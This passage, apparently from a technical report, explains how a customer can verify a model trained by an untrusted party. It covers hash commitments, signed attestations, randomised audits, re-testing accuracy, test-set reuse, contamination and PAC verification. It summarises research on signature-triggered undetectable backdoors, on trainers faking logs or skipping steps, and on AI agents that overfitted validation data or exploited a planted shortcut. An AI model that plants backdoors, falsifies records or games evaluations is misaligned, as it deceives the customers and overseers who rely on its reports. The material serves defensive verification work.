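The altered log ends in 987, which doesn't match the 604 the company already holds. With the toy function, the trainer could adjust another entry to get back to 604, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs. The trainer first hashes each entry together with its position in the log, so that nobody can swap two entries. Su and colleagues also do this. The trainer then hashes neighbouring results together until one value, the root, remains.

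```
root                    833
                    /         \
pairs            979           551
                /   \         /   \
hashes        580   818     378   692
entries       912   455     310   268
```

To prove that the second entry was 455, the trainer reveals that entry and two other hashes, 580 and 551. The company computes H(2, 455) = 818, then H(580, 818) = 979, then H(979, 551) = 833, and compares the result with the root it received earlier. If the trainer changes the entry to 355, the root becomes 239.

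The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. For one entry out of 10,000, the trainer has to reveal at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256. To check an early entry in a hash chain, the company would also need every later entry. The advantage of a chain is that the trainer can extend it as the run proceeds. If the trainer sends the company the latest hash every few minutes, it can't improve the early part of the log once it knows how the run ended.

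Neither structure links the log to the delivered model, so a trainer could commit to the genuine log of some other run. To prevent this, Su and colleagues put saved states of the model in the tree and check that the first matches the agreed base model and the last matches the delivered one. Each state in between is both the end of one stretch of training and the start of the next, so the trainer can't supply a convenient starting point for each stretch separately.

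### Signed statements

A hash in an email doesn't prove who sent it. Software developers already have a standard way to attach a signed claim to a file, and the same format works for models. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a list of files with their hashes (the subject), a claim about them (the predicate), and a field giving the type of claim. SLSA (2023), a project that sets standards for software supply chains, gives an example in which the result PASSED is attached to the hash of one version of source code, along with the hash of the test configuration and the names of the tests that passed.

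The trainer of the message-sorting model could report the model's accuracy in the same form. The subject would be the hash of the final weights, and the predicate would give 460 correct answers out of 500 and the hash of the validation file. One signature can cover all of a model's files. In the format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes for models, the trainer signs a single list containing the hashes of the weights, configuration and datasets.

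Signing used to depend on a secret key that the owner had to guard for years. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a free alternative that creates a new key for each signature and keeps it only in memory. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a company account, and receives a short-lived certificate that links the key to that identity. The signer then signs the file and stores the signature and certificate in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this for every machine-learning pipeline, partly because the log helps a company notice a rogue insider who signs a model in its name, though this works only if someone at the company watches the log.

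A valid signature proves who made a claim and which files it covers, but not that the claim is true. If the message-sorting model scores 78%, the trainer can still sign a statement that it scores 92%, and every signature check will pass. Tan and colleagues warn that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor either.

The signature still has some value in a dispute, because a trainer that signed the figure of 92% can't later deny having reported it or claim that the figure was for a different model. A signed statement from the company's own evaluator, or from a testing firm with no stake in the result, is better evidence than the same statement from the trainer.

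Tan and colleagues propose a gate that automatically checks such statements before a model enters a company's systems, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. It quarantines models that lack evidence, which seems sensible while so few models come with signed records. The paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no results yet, so it's not known how often the gate would hold up legitimate models.

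### Why the commitment comes first

The trainer must commit to the final model before anyone chooses the test questions or the training steps to audit. Otherwise it could train on the test questions, or properly carry out only the steps the verifier will re-run and invent the rest. For example, if the verifier divides the 10,000 steps into 20 stretches of 500 and announces in advance which two it will check, the trainer could skip 90% of the work and still be certain to pass.

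For the message-sorting job, a safe order would be:

1. The company places the order and gives the trainer a hash of its held-out set, without the messages.
2. The trainer finishes the run and sends the hash of the final weights and the root of its tree.
3. The company confirms receipt, then draws the stretches to audit at random.
4. The trainer hands over the model and the evidence for those stretches, and the company checks everything against the hashes.
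5. The company runs the model on the held-out set.

The hash in step 1 protects the trainer. Without it, a company that wanted to avoid paying could look for messages the finished model gets wrong and call them the test set. This procedure can't help check the reported 92%, because the trainer has had the validation file from the start.

The random draw needs some care. It would be convenient to compute it from the trainer's own commitment, because both sides could repeat the calculation, but the trainer could then try out different commitments. Suppose it invented ten of the 20 stretches and the audit covers two. Both will be honest ones with probability (10/20) × (9/19), or about 24%. The trainer can change an unimportant byte in its records, such as a timestamp, and recompute the draw until the result suits it, which takes about four attempts on average. Su and colleagues prevent this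 by mixing in a random value that doesn't exist until after the trainer has posted its commitments:

seed = H("audit" ‖ model root ‖ state root ‖ later random value),

where ‖ means joining the pieces into one text. The later value may come from a public service that publishes random numbers or from the next block of a blockchain. A company that trusts itself could simply roll dice after step 2, but then the trainer would have to believe that the dice were fair.

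### Is the log plausible?

The company can check whether the numbers in the report are consistent before it pays to re-run anything. Three passes through 500,000 messages of 100 tokens each come to 150 million tokens, and so do 10,000 steps of 15,000 tokens each. If the totals differed, at least one entry would be wrong.

The computing time is a stronger test. The job's 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations take five GPU-hours at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which matches the reported four H100s for 75 minutes. If the log instead showed one H100 for one hour, the chip would have had to perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about twice its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The peak is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, but even then the chip would have had to run at its theoretical limit for the whole hour, and the report should have mentioned the lower precision.

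Keeping that log would also need more memory than the 80 GB on a standard H100. The weights take 16 GB, the optimiser state 64 GB and the gradient another 16 GB at two bytes per value, which adds up to 96 GB. A trainer can get round this, for example by moving some of the data to the host computer, but that usually slows the run down.

Less extreme lies are harder to detect. If the trainer stopped after 5,000 steps and truthfully reported two and a half GPU-hours, the implied speed for the full job would be 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 80% of the peak. That is suspiciously fast, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out. If the trainer used LoRA when the company had ordered full fine-tuning, the number of operations would fall by roughly a third, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. At the same speed, the run would take about 50 minutes on the four H100s instead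 of 75, which could easily pass for an efficient full run. The trainer could also leave the machines idle long enough to match the expected time.

Another check is to look at how quickly the model learned. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs MLPerf Training, a benchmark in which companies compete to train a given model to a given quality in the shortest time. One of its tasks is to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from random weights to a validation loss of 3.3. Competitors may adjust only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up. *Technical Dive into AMD’s MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the task was still in use in June 2026.

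Faster hardware should shorten each training step without reducing the amount of data the model needs. MLPerf therefore compares each submission with Reference Convergence Points, which record how much training the reference version needed to reach the target. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* explains that a valid submission must not reach the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference. A run that does may have used a different training method or easier data. Every submission has to pass the checking program in MLCommons' *MLPerf Logging*.

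Honest runs vary too, so one lucky run proves little. According to MLCommons' 2024 page *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, the organisers require several runs, drop the fastest and slowest, and average the others, but the results for most tasks are still uncertain by about 5%. The page also describes a milder response to fast learning, which is to scale the time to the expected number of passes. If the reference needs ten passes and a submission reaches the target in eight passes and 80 minutes, its time would count as 100 minutes.

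The company could do something similar on a small scale with three reference runs of its own, which would cost about $30 to $70 in total. If they all needed around 7,000 steps to reach a loss of 0.31 and the trainer logged that loss after 2,000, the company should ask why. This makes little sense for one cheap job, because the company could use the model from a reference run and not need the trainer. It becomes worthwhile when the company orders many similar jobs.

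The company would also have to decide how large a difference to accept, and it should test that limit on runs where it already knows the right answer. *RSIBench-Infra* does this for its own checks, which compare an agent's training code with reference values. It runs them on one version known to be good and two deliberately broken versions, one that never updates the weights and one that uses the wrong learning rate. The researchers note that passing these tests validates a check only for that job.

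The arithmetic and convergence checks both rely on a log that the trainer wrote. A trainer that knows roughly what a real loss curve looks like can imitate one, add random variation and space the timestamps 0.45 seconds apart, the interval four H100s would produce. To catch that, the company has to test the model or re-run some of the steps.

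## Measuring the reported accuracy again

The most direct way to check an accuracy figure is to run the delivered model on labelled examples that the trainer has never seen. For the message-sorting model, this run takes less than a minute on one GPU. Labelling the examples takes far longer, about four hours for 1,000 messages at 15 seconds each.

### The procedure

The company would go through five steps:

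1. Before the job starts, write down the metric (the share of messages sorted correctly) and the margin, which is how far below the reported figure a new measurement may fall.
2. Draw a held-out set at random from the kind of messages the model will have to sort, and label it.
3. Receive the hash of the final weights before showing the trainer any test message, for the reasons given in the section on recording a run.
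4. Run the delivered model on the whole set, once.
5. Accept the model if its accuracy is within the margin. Otherwise reject it or investigate.

Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong, because new examples can be harder than old ones even when the trainer is honest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using the original methods. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because developers had tuned their models to the old tests.

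The company can avoid most of this problem by drawing the validation file and the held-out set at random from a single pool. A large gap between the two scores then probably comes from the trainer's use of the validation file. If the company prefers to test on messages that arrived after the job, which can't have leaked, it should also run an older sorting model on both sets. If the older model also scores three points lower on the new messages, they are probably harder.

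A provider that keeps the weights could answer the test with a better model than the one it later serves. A later section covers cryptographic proofs of a reported score, which address this case.

### How many test messages are enough

Suppose the model sorts 890 of 1,000 new messages correctly, or 89%, against the reported 92%. If its true accuracy were 92%, the measured accuracy would vary by chance with a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or 0.86 percentage points. The result is 3.5 standard errors below 92%, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The company can be confident that the model doesn't sort 92% of new messages correctly.

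The lower score doesn't show that the trainer lied. The trainer measured 92% on only 500 messages, so its figure is uncertain too. If the model's true accuracy were 90% on both sets of messages, a gap of at least three points in this direction would appear by chance about once in 30 times. The company can settle part of the question by running the delivered model on the validation file. A result far from 460 correct answers would mean that the reported score was wrong or belonged to another model. If the count is 460, the trainer reported its measurement correctly, and the lower score on new messages comes from luck, from picking the best of many versions, or from training on the file.

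The margin determines how often the test is wrong. With 1,000 messages and a margin of two points, the company accepts any model that sorts at least 900 correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 92% fails about 1% of the time. A model at 88% passes about 3% of the time, and one at 89% passes about 17% of the time. The model from a run that stopped halfway, at 78%, has practically no chance of passing.

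To estimate the accuracy without assuming anything about its value, the company can use Hoeffding's inequality. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for k models chosen without looking at the n test items:

Pr[any measured accuracy is off by more than ε] ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

For one model, an error of at most two points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05. That gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 messages, which would take around 19 hours to label. Halving the permitted error to one point quadruples the number to about 18,400. Hoeffding's inequality gives a large number because it has to hold even for a model with accuracy near 50%, where chance variation is largest. If the company is fairly sure that the accuracy is around 92%, the usual normal approximation gives about 710 messages.

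### Comparison with the base model

A customer may also want to know whether the training improved the model at all. The most sensitive method is to run the base model and the trained model on the same messages, so that an unusually hard batch affects both. McNemar's test then ignores every message that both models got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number that only the trained model sorted correctly and c the number that only the base model did. If the two models were equally good, each of these b + c messages would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

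p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m.

For example, suppose that the two models differ on ten messages out of 1,000 and the trained model is right on nine of them. Then p = (10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 1%, so the improvement is statistically significant. But the gain is only (9 − 1) / 1,000, or 0.8 points, and few customers would pay for that. Ding and Zhan therefore pass a model only if p is at most 5% and the gain reaches a margin fixed in advance, which they set at six to eight points depending on the task. They made each held-out set large enough to reliably detect a gain as small as the margin.

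Passing this test doesn't confirm the reported accuracy. If the base model sorts 330 of the 1,000 messages correctly and the trained model sorts 890, the gain is 56 points and p is practically zero, but the trained model's accuracy is 89%, below the reported 92%.

### Runs that train but don't learn

Ding and Zhan tested their acceptance test on the deliberately spoiled runs described earlier. They fine-tuned four base models, three times for each condition. The faults included swapped labels, labels made wrong at random, and a common configuration mistake, computing the loss over the whole text instead of only the label. The table gives the accuracy on held-out messages.

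| Base model | Before training | Correct training | Swapped labels | Noisy labels | Loss on whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.328 | 0.784 | 0.038 | 0.335 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.329 | 0.791 | 0.040 | 0.335 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.307 | 0.797 | 0.045 | 0.386 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.239 | 0.755 | 0.033 | 0.216 | 0.717 |

All 12 correctly trained models passed the acceptance test, and all 12 trained on swapped labels failed it. Of the 12 trained on noisy labels, 11 failed and one had learned enough to pass. The configuration mistake did little harm on this task, and all 12 models trained with it passed. Ding and Zhan define a run that trains but doesn't learn as one that looks healthy during training and fails this test, so the claim that the test catches every such run is true by definition.

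They also built a detector to raise the alarm before a run ends. Every ten steps, it measures the model's loss on 64 clean examples and subtracts the training loss. If the labels are wrong, this gap grows because the model fits them increasingly well while its loss on the clean examples rises. Checking a run repeatedly would normally produce many false alarms, so the detector turns changes in the gap into a running score that starts at 1 and is not expected to rise in a healthy run. By Ville's inequality, this score reaches 20 in at most one in 20 healthy runs, however often anyone checks it.

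The detector caught 11 of the 12 runs with swapped labels and raised no false alarms in 36 healthy runs, but it caught none of the 11 failed runs with noisy labels. Its alarms came at a median of step 250 out of 300, so stopping there would save only a sixth of the computing. The controller must be able to measure the losses itself while the job runs, because a dishonest trainer could report false ones.

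None of the 38 agent deliveries described earlier contained a model that had failed to learn. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence, even if the trials were independent. The deliveries also came from only four tasks. On a fifth task, which Ding and Zhan excluded because even their own configuration failed, 12 runs trained without learning. In the worst episode on that task, the agent retrained the model 15 times, at a cost of $10.98, without improving on the base model.

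An ambiguous request can bring the failure back. In a separate trial with a deliberately ambiguous request and a planted trap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini made the loss mistake in all five of their runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made it in two of five. In this trial, correct training raised accuracy by 0.45, while the mistake lowered it by 0.49. Human engineers working with an AI assistant missed one such failure in five runs.

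The test can also reject good work. On a function-calling task that the base model already did well, the test failed four of 12 runs, spread across three agents and a simple baseline program, because there was too little room for improvement. A controller that requires a minimum gain should first check that good training can achieve it.

### How reusing a test set inflates scores

The calculations so far assume that the test results had no influence on the model. That stops being true once the trainer learns its score and tries again. Suppose the trainer submits 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 92% and with errors independent of the others'. On a test of 1,000 messages, the best score will on average be 94.8%, which is 3.24 standard errors, or 2.8 percentage points, above the true accuracy.

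Real models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so the usual effect is smaller. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure it. In each trial they took 30 sets of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and picked the best twice, once using the test set and once using separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, where both methods picked the same settings in nearly half of the trials. On MRPC, a much smaller collection of sentence pairs, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise finds no such overfitting in about 60% of tuning runs.

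These results are reassuring about an honest trainer that searches at random, but they are little evidence about one that wants to exploit the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that a procedure that looks quite respectable can badly inflate held-out accuracy. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random columns and random labels, so no method could truly beat 50%, and put half of the examples in a held-out set. An analyst picks the 500 columns that best match the labels in the training half, keeping only columns that match in the same direction in the held-out half, and combines them into one classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set is over 63%, because each column check revealed a little about the held-out labels and the classifier combined that information.

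### Revealing less with each score

Collecting a new test set for every attempt would solve the problem, but it's expensive. In 2015 two groups proposed ways to reuse the same test set safely by limiting what each answer reveals about it.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of one point, a trainer that submits five models might see the following:

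| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 88% |
| 2 | 88.6% | 88% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 89% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 89% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 91% |

The trainer can't tell whether its second model was slightly better or much worse than its first, so it can't exploit small differences. The shown score can rise only about 100 times, however many models the trainer submits. If a test instead gives exact scores, an attacker can submit k random lists of answers, keep those that score above average and take a majority vote. This inflates the final score in proportion to √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions gives ten times the inflation. Under the Ladder, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with k.

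Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and the ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does not harm honest competitors. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, in which its scores stayed close to the true values while the ordinary method's did not.

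The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the trainer receives only the training score, which it could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, the trainer receives the held-out score with random noise added, and the method deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the method stops returning scores. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false 63% accuracy. The experiment supports the method, but it used a lower threshold than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover those settings.

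Researchers later found weaknesses in the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls, so a contractor that bids under several names weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that publishing several scores per model also weakens the protection, because many more submissions can then be the best on some measure. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions. Even when the benchmark published only new record totals, the attacker's final entry falsely took first place in 48.5% of trials on average. When the benchmark published the separate task scores of every model that no earlier model had beaten on every task, this rose to 95.2%. A company that wants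 to reuse its test set should therefore give the trainer one overall figure, with no breakdown by type of message. The attack doesn't show how often ordinary developers have this problem.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told an AI research agent only whether each new model beat its previous best. On all eight datasets, the agent did at least as well as when it saw exact scores. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, they could also give 95% confidence intervals of ±0.6 to ±2.5 points for the classification tasks.

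The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of the 102 points where the score had improved, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the score on data the agent had never seen. Bertran and colleagues then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens. It fell short of the original validation score in all 38 of these cases, but in only six of the other 64. A controller could run the same check on a suspicious result, though this would require another training run.

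For the message-sorting job, the simplest rule is to answer only "pass" or "fail" and to stop at the first pass. Every model before the last then gets a "fail", so the trainer learns almost nothing from the answers, and Hoeffding's inequality applies with k equal to the number of attempts allowed. Allowing ten attempts with a two-point error requires about 7,500 messages, compared with 4,600 for one.

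### Test questions in the training data

A held-out set is useless if the model has trained on it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when fine-tuning data overlaps with the test, the loss falls, the accuracy rises and no measurement made during training looks unusual. The controller needs test examples that could not have been in the training data, such as ones written or collected after training.

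The inflation can be large. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied 74 models given known amounts of contamination. By their measure, leaked test items raised accuracy by 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a control model trained only on legitimate data showed no rise. Among 47 public models, contamination was mostly uniform and so rarely changed the ranking. A stable ranking helps a customer choose between models, but it doesn't help a controller decide whether a reported accuracy of 92% is true.

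Test questions may also have leaked into the base model before the delegated training began. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks, giving each model a few test questions as a prompt. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their options and answers. An honest trainer that starts from such a model will report an inflated score. The paper proposes recalculating the score with every leaked question marked wrong. If the model answers 890 of 1,000 questions correctly and 30 of those had leaked, its score falls from 89% to 86%. This is deliberately pessimistic, since leaving out the 30 questions would give 88.7%.

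Private customer messages are unlikely to appear in a public base model's training data, but companies can contaminate their own tests. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), the report on a Turkish decision-making model, discloses that 887 of the 937 texts in one held-out file also appeared in the validation pool. The company in the example should search for duplicates and near-duplicates before labeling, since customers often send the same complaint twice.

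The same report describes an acceptance check that was too easy. One version of the model had to recognise prompt injections, which are messages that try to hijack an AI system. It passed the check with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.991 out of 1 on 224 examples from older collections, but caught only 106 of 217 attacks on a separate benchmark. The examples in the check didn't resemble the harder cases. BaitBench's hidden tests exposed a similar gap, but in that case the agents had exploited a planted shortcut.

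### When the controller has no test data

A controller sometimes has no suitable test examples. This is common in federated learning, where *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes server-held test data as a strong and often impractical assumption. *Federated Testing (FedTest)* (2025) says that a server with comprehensive data would do better to use it for training than for testing.

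FedTest uses cross-testing instead. In each round, the participants send their updated models to the server and to a few participants chosen as testers. Each tester measures the models' accuracy on its own data and reports the results to the server. No patient record leaves its hospital, but the testers receive the other hospitals' models.

The controller now has to trust the testers. If five hospitals report accuracies of 90%, 91%, 89%, 91% and 20% for the same model, the average is 76% but the median is 90%, so the median limits the effect of a minority of false reports. It doesn't show whether the fifth hospital lied. That hospital's patients may be different and the model may fail on them, in which case the 20% is the most important of the five results.

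*On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) argues that an evaluator needs test data that represent the whole population to judge other participants' models well. But an evaluator whose data are representative enough to expose malicious updates could train a good model from those data alone, so it gains little from the collaboration. This problem matters less for the message-sorting company, which may have enough labelled messages to test a model but lack the equipment or expertise to train one.

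### What no score can show

A test score measures the model's average behaviour on inputs like those in the test. It can't confirm a process claim, and it gives little information about rare inputs. If a trigger phrase appears in one message in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 messages has only a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the company would see just one more wrong answer among about 80.

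More testing doesn't necessarily reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own held-out data and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

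The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it answers exactly as the honest model would. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, as long as nobody can forge the signatures, no practical amount of querying will find an input on which the two models differ. Any test the bank could run would therefore give both models the same score.

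That theorem applies to any classifier, but only against a tester who can't look inside it. Someone who examines the weights might notice the extra mechanism. Under other standard assumptions in cryptography and complexity theory, the researchers also prove that a backdoor can be hidden in some simpler types of model, including a neural network with one hidden layer, even from someone who has the weights and the training data. They don't prove this for large language models such as the one in the example.

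The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but the obvious methods are unreliable. Further training may leave the signature mechanism intact. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt the hidden signal, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the firm's changes to an application will be, and too much noise also makes the model less accurate on unaltered applications.

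Checking the training process can help when the method is standard, but in the stronger construction the firm follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The check therefore has to cover the source of randomness too. In the running example, the company should choose the random seed itself rather than accept the 1234 in the trainer's report.

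## Verifying that the model is close to the best achievable

Suppose the buyer in Shafer's example tests the $1,000,000 model on a fresh held-out set and it scores the promised 80%. The report is accurate, but the model may still be a bad purchase, because a competent trainer might have reached 95% on the same task. Such gaps can be large. In PostTrainBench, the best agent's models averaged less than half the score of the versions tuned by the base models' makers. A buyer who saw only the agent's score could not have detected this gap.

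In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) propose PAC verification, in which a verifier with few labelled examples exchanges messages with an untrusted trainer and ends up either rejecting or holding a model that is close to the best achievable. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical account of learning from examples. More testing of the delivered model can't show that it is close to the best, because the tests measure only that model, and neither can checking the training process, because a run that happened exactly as reported can still produce a poor model.

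### The definition

"Best" means best in a stated class H, a fixed set of candidate models such as all decision trees of a certain size. For yes/no labels, the error of a model h is the probability that it mislabels a random example (x, y) from the distribution D of real cases:

L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y].

L(H) is the lowest error that models in H can achieve. Let h now stand for the verifier's final output, which is either a model or the word "reject". For every D and every choice of ε and δ, the protocol must satisfy two conditions:

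Completeness: Pr[h ≠ reject and L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ, if the trainer follows the protocol.

Soundness: Pr[h ≠ reject and L(h) > L(H) + ε] ≤ δ, whatever the trainer does.

If the best model in the class is 95% accurate and ε is two percentage points, the verifier will almost never accept a model below 93%. This holds even if a dishonest trainer has unlimited computing power, but the work required of the verifier and an honest trainer must grow only polynomially.

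### When a perfect model exists

Sometimes the buyer knows that some model in the class makes no errors at all. Then L(H) = 0, and the only question is whether the delivered model's error is at most ε. The verifier can run it on m labelled examples and reject at the first mistake. A model with error above ε survives with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below δ once

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

With ε and δ both at 5%, 60 examples are enough. Learning such a model takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. The 60 doesn't depend on d, so the saving grows without limit as d increases.

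Under the strict rule, a model with 99% accuracy would fail the 60-example test about 45% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore allow a few mistakes, which they calculate requires on the order of 1/ε² examples. Their version also works when the best model has an error of up to ε/2.

### Why the general case is hard

Some customer messages are ambiguous and some labels are wrong, so no perfect sorting model exists and nobody knows the best possible accuracy. The verifier can easily measure the delivered model's error, but L(H) depends on every model in the class. Finding the model that best fits a small sample doesn't give a reliable estimate of L(H), because with d examples or fewer, the class may contain a model that fits them perfectly even if the labels are random.

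In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) turn this difficulty into a lower bound, for every class, on the number of examples the verifier needs. They take d inputs that the class can label in every combination and compare two situations. In the first, the labels are fair coin flips, so no model beats 50% accuracy. In the second, each input has a preferred label that appears with probability 1/2 + 4ε, and some model in the class predicts all the preferred labels. A dishonest trainer in the second situation can send exactly what an honest trainer would send in the first, so the verifier has to use its own examples to tell the two situations apart.

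An input that appears only once doesn't help the verifier tell the two situations apart, because the verifier doesn't know which label is preferred. The verifier therefore needs inputs that repeat. Two labels for the same input agree with probability 1/2 in the first situation and 1/2 + 32ε² in the second. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs of examples with the same input. Since m random examples contain about m²/(2d) such pairs, m must be on the order of √d/ε². The exact theorem is that, for δ = 1/3, the verifier needs at least (C√d − c)/ε² examples for some positive constants C and c. Learning without help takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so a trainer's help can at best replace d with √d.

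### Certificates for threshold models

For one simple class, Goldwasser and colleagues come close to that limit. A single threshold illustrates their construction. Each message has a score x between 0 and 1, and the model marks it urgent if x is at least t. The trainer must prove that no choice of t works well. It names two points a ≤ b and claims that 10% of all messages are urgent but score below a, while another 10% are not urgent but score b or higher. If t is below a, the model wrongly marks the second group urgent. If t is a or higher, it misses the first group. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 10%, and the verifier can check the claim by counting how many of its own labelled messages fall into each group.

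The pair (a, b) is called a certificate of loss. If the best threshold has an error of 20%, an honest trainer can always find a certificate proving that every threshold has an error of at least 10%, but perhaps not one proving a higher bound. The final guarantee, L(h) ≤ 2L(H) + ε, is therefore weaker than the definition above. A buyer with a small ε would reject the model with 80% accuracy if 95% were possible, but might accept it if the best possible were 90%.

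With one threshold, verification takes as many examples as learning. The saving appears when there are d thresholds, for example because messages arrive at d branches and each branch has its own cut-off. The trainer sends a model and one certificate per branch, which together define 2d groups and the share of messages in each. Let ℓ be the total error that the certificates claim to prove. The verifier then does the following:

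1. It estimates the model's error to within ε/6 and rejects if the estimate exceeds 2ℓ + ε/3.
2. It sorts its own examples into the 2d groups, plus one for everything else, and rejects if the shares don't match the trainer's claims.
3. Otherwise it accepts the model.

If both tests give the right answer, an accepted model has an error of at most 2ℓ + ε/2, and no model in the class has an error below ℓ − ε/4. The accepted model's error is therefore at most 2L(H) + ε.

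Step 2 is the reason the verifier needs fewer examples. Estimating 2d + 1 unknown shares takes a number of examples proportional to d, but testing claimed shares takes only about √d, because the verifier can count the pairs of examples that share a group. Suppose the trainer claims that messages are spread evenly over 10,000 groups, when they fall into only 5,000 of them. Among 500 examples, about 12 pairs would share a group if the claim were true, compared with about 25 in reality. The verifier will usually notice the difference, even though at least 9,500 groups contain none of its examples.

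Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the verifier needs O(√d log(d) log(1/δ)/ε⁶) examples, while learning needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε². They also show that a learner without the trainer's help still needs on the order of d/log(d) examples even if it accepts the same factor of 2, so the weaker guarantee doesn't explain the saving. The sixth power is a serious problem, however, because at ε = 0.05, 1/ε⁶ is 64 million and 1/ε² is 400. If we ignore the constants, verification needs fewer examples than learning only when d is in the tens of trillions. The researchers believe that a better test would reduce the sixth power to a square.

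### Checking a summary of the data

Mutreja and Shafer remove the factor of 2 with a different method. Their models output "yes" when x falls inside any of d intervals. The trainer divides the range of x into 12d/ε pieces, each with an equal share of the trainer's examples, and reports the shares of "yes" and "no" labels in each piece. The verifier tests this summary against its own examples, much as before, then computes the best set of intervals from the summary.

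This works because d intervals have only 2d endpoints, so their boundaries fall in at most 2d of the pieces, which together hold a fraction ε/6 of the summarised data. The buyer relies only on a checked summary of the data, not on the trainer's own model.

The verifier needs O(√d log(1/δ)/ε^2.5) examples. Ignoring constants, that is about 540,000 when d = 10,000 and ε and δ are both 5%, compared with 4 million to learn the model. But the honest trainer needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples, or 16 trillion. Few sellers would collect that much data to prove the quality of a model they could have trained on 4 million examples, though a better protocol might require less.

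Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduce the number of examples the verifier needs for k intervals to O(√k/ε²), which matches the lower bound. They also give a protocol for k separate rectangles in n dimensions, where the verifier's number of examples grows as k^(6/7) log^n(k), multiplied by a large power of 1/ε. For 10,000 rectangles in the plane, k^(6/7) is about 2,700, but the logarithms multiply it by about 85, so the protocol saves examples only when k is far larger. Their analysis assumes the honest trainer has a complete description of the distribution instead of examples, so it doesn't establish what resources a trainer working from examples would need.

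### Where verification saves nothing

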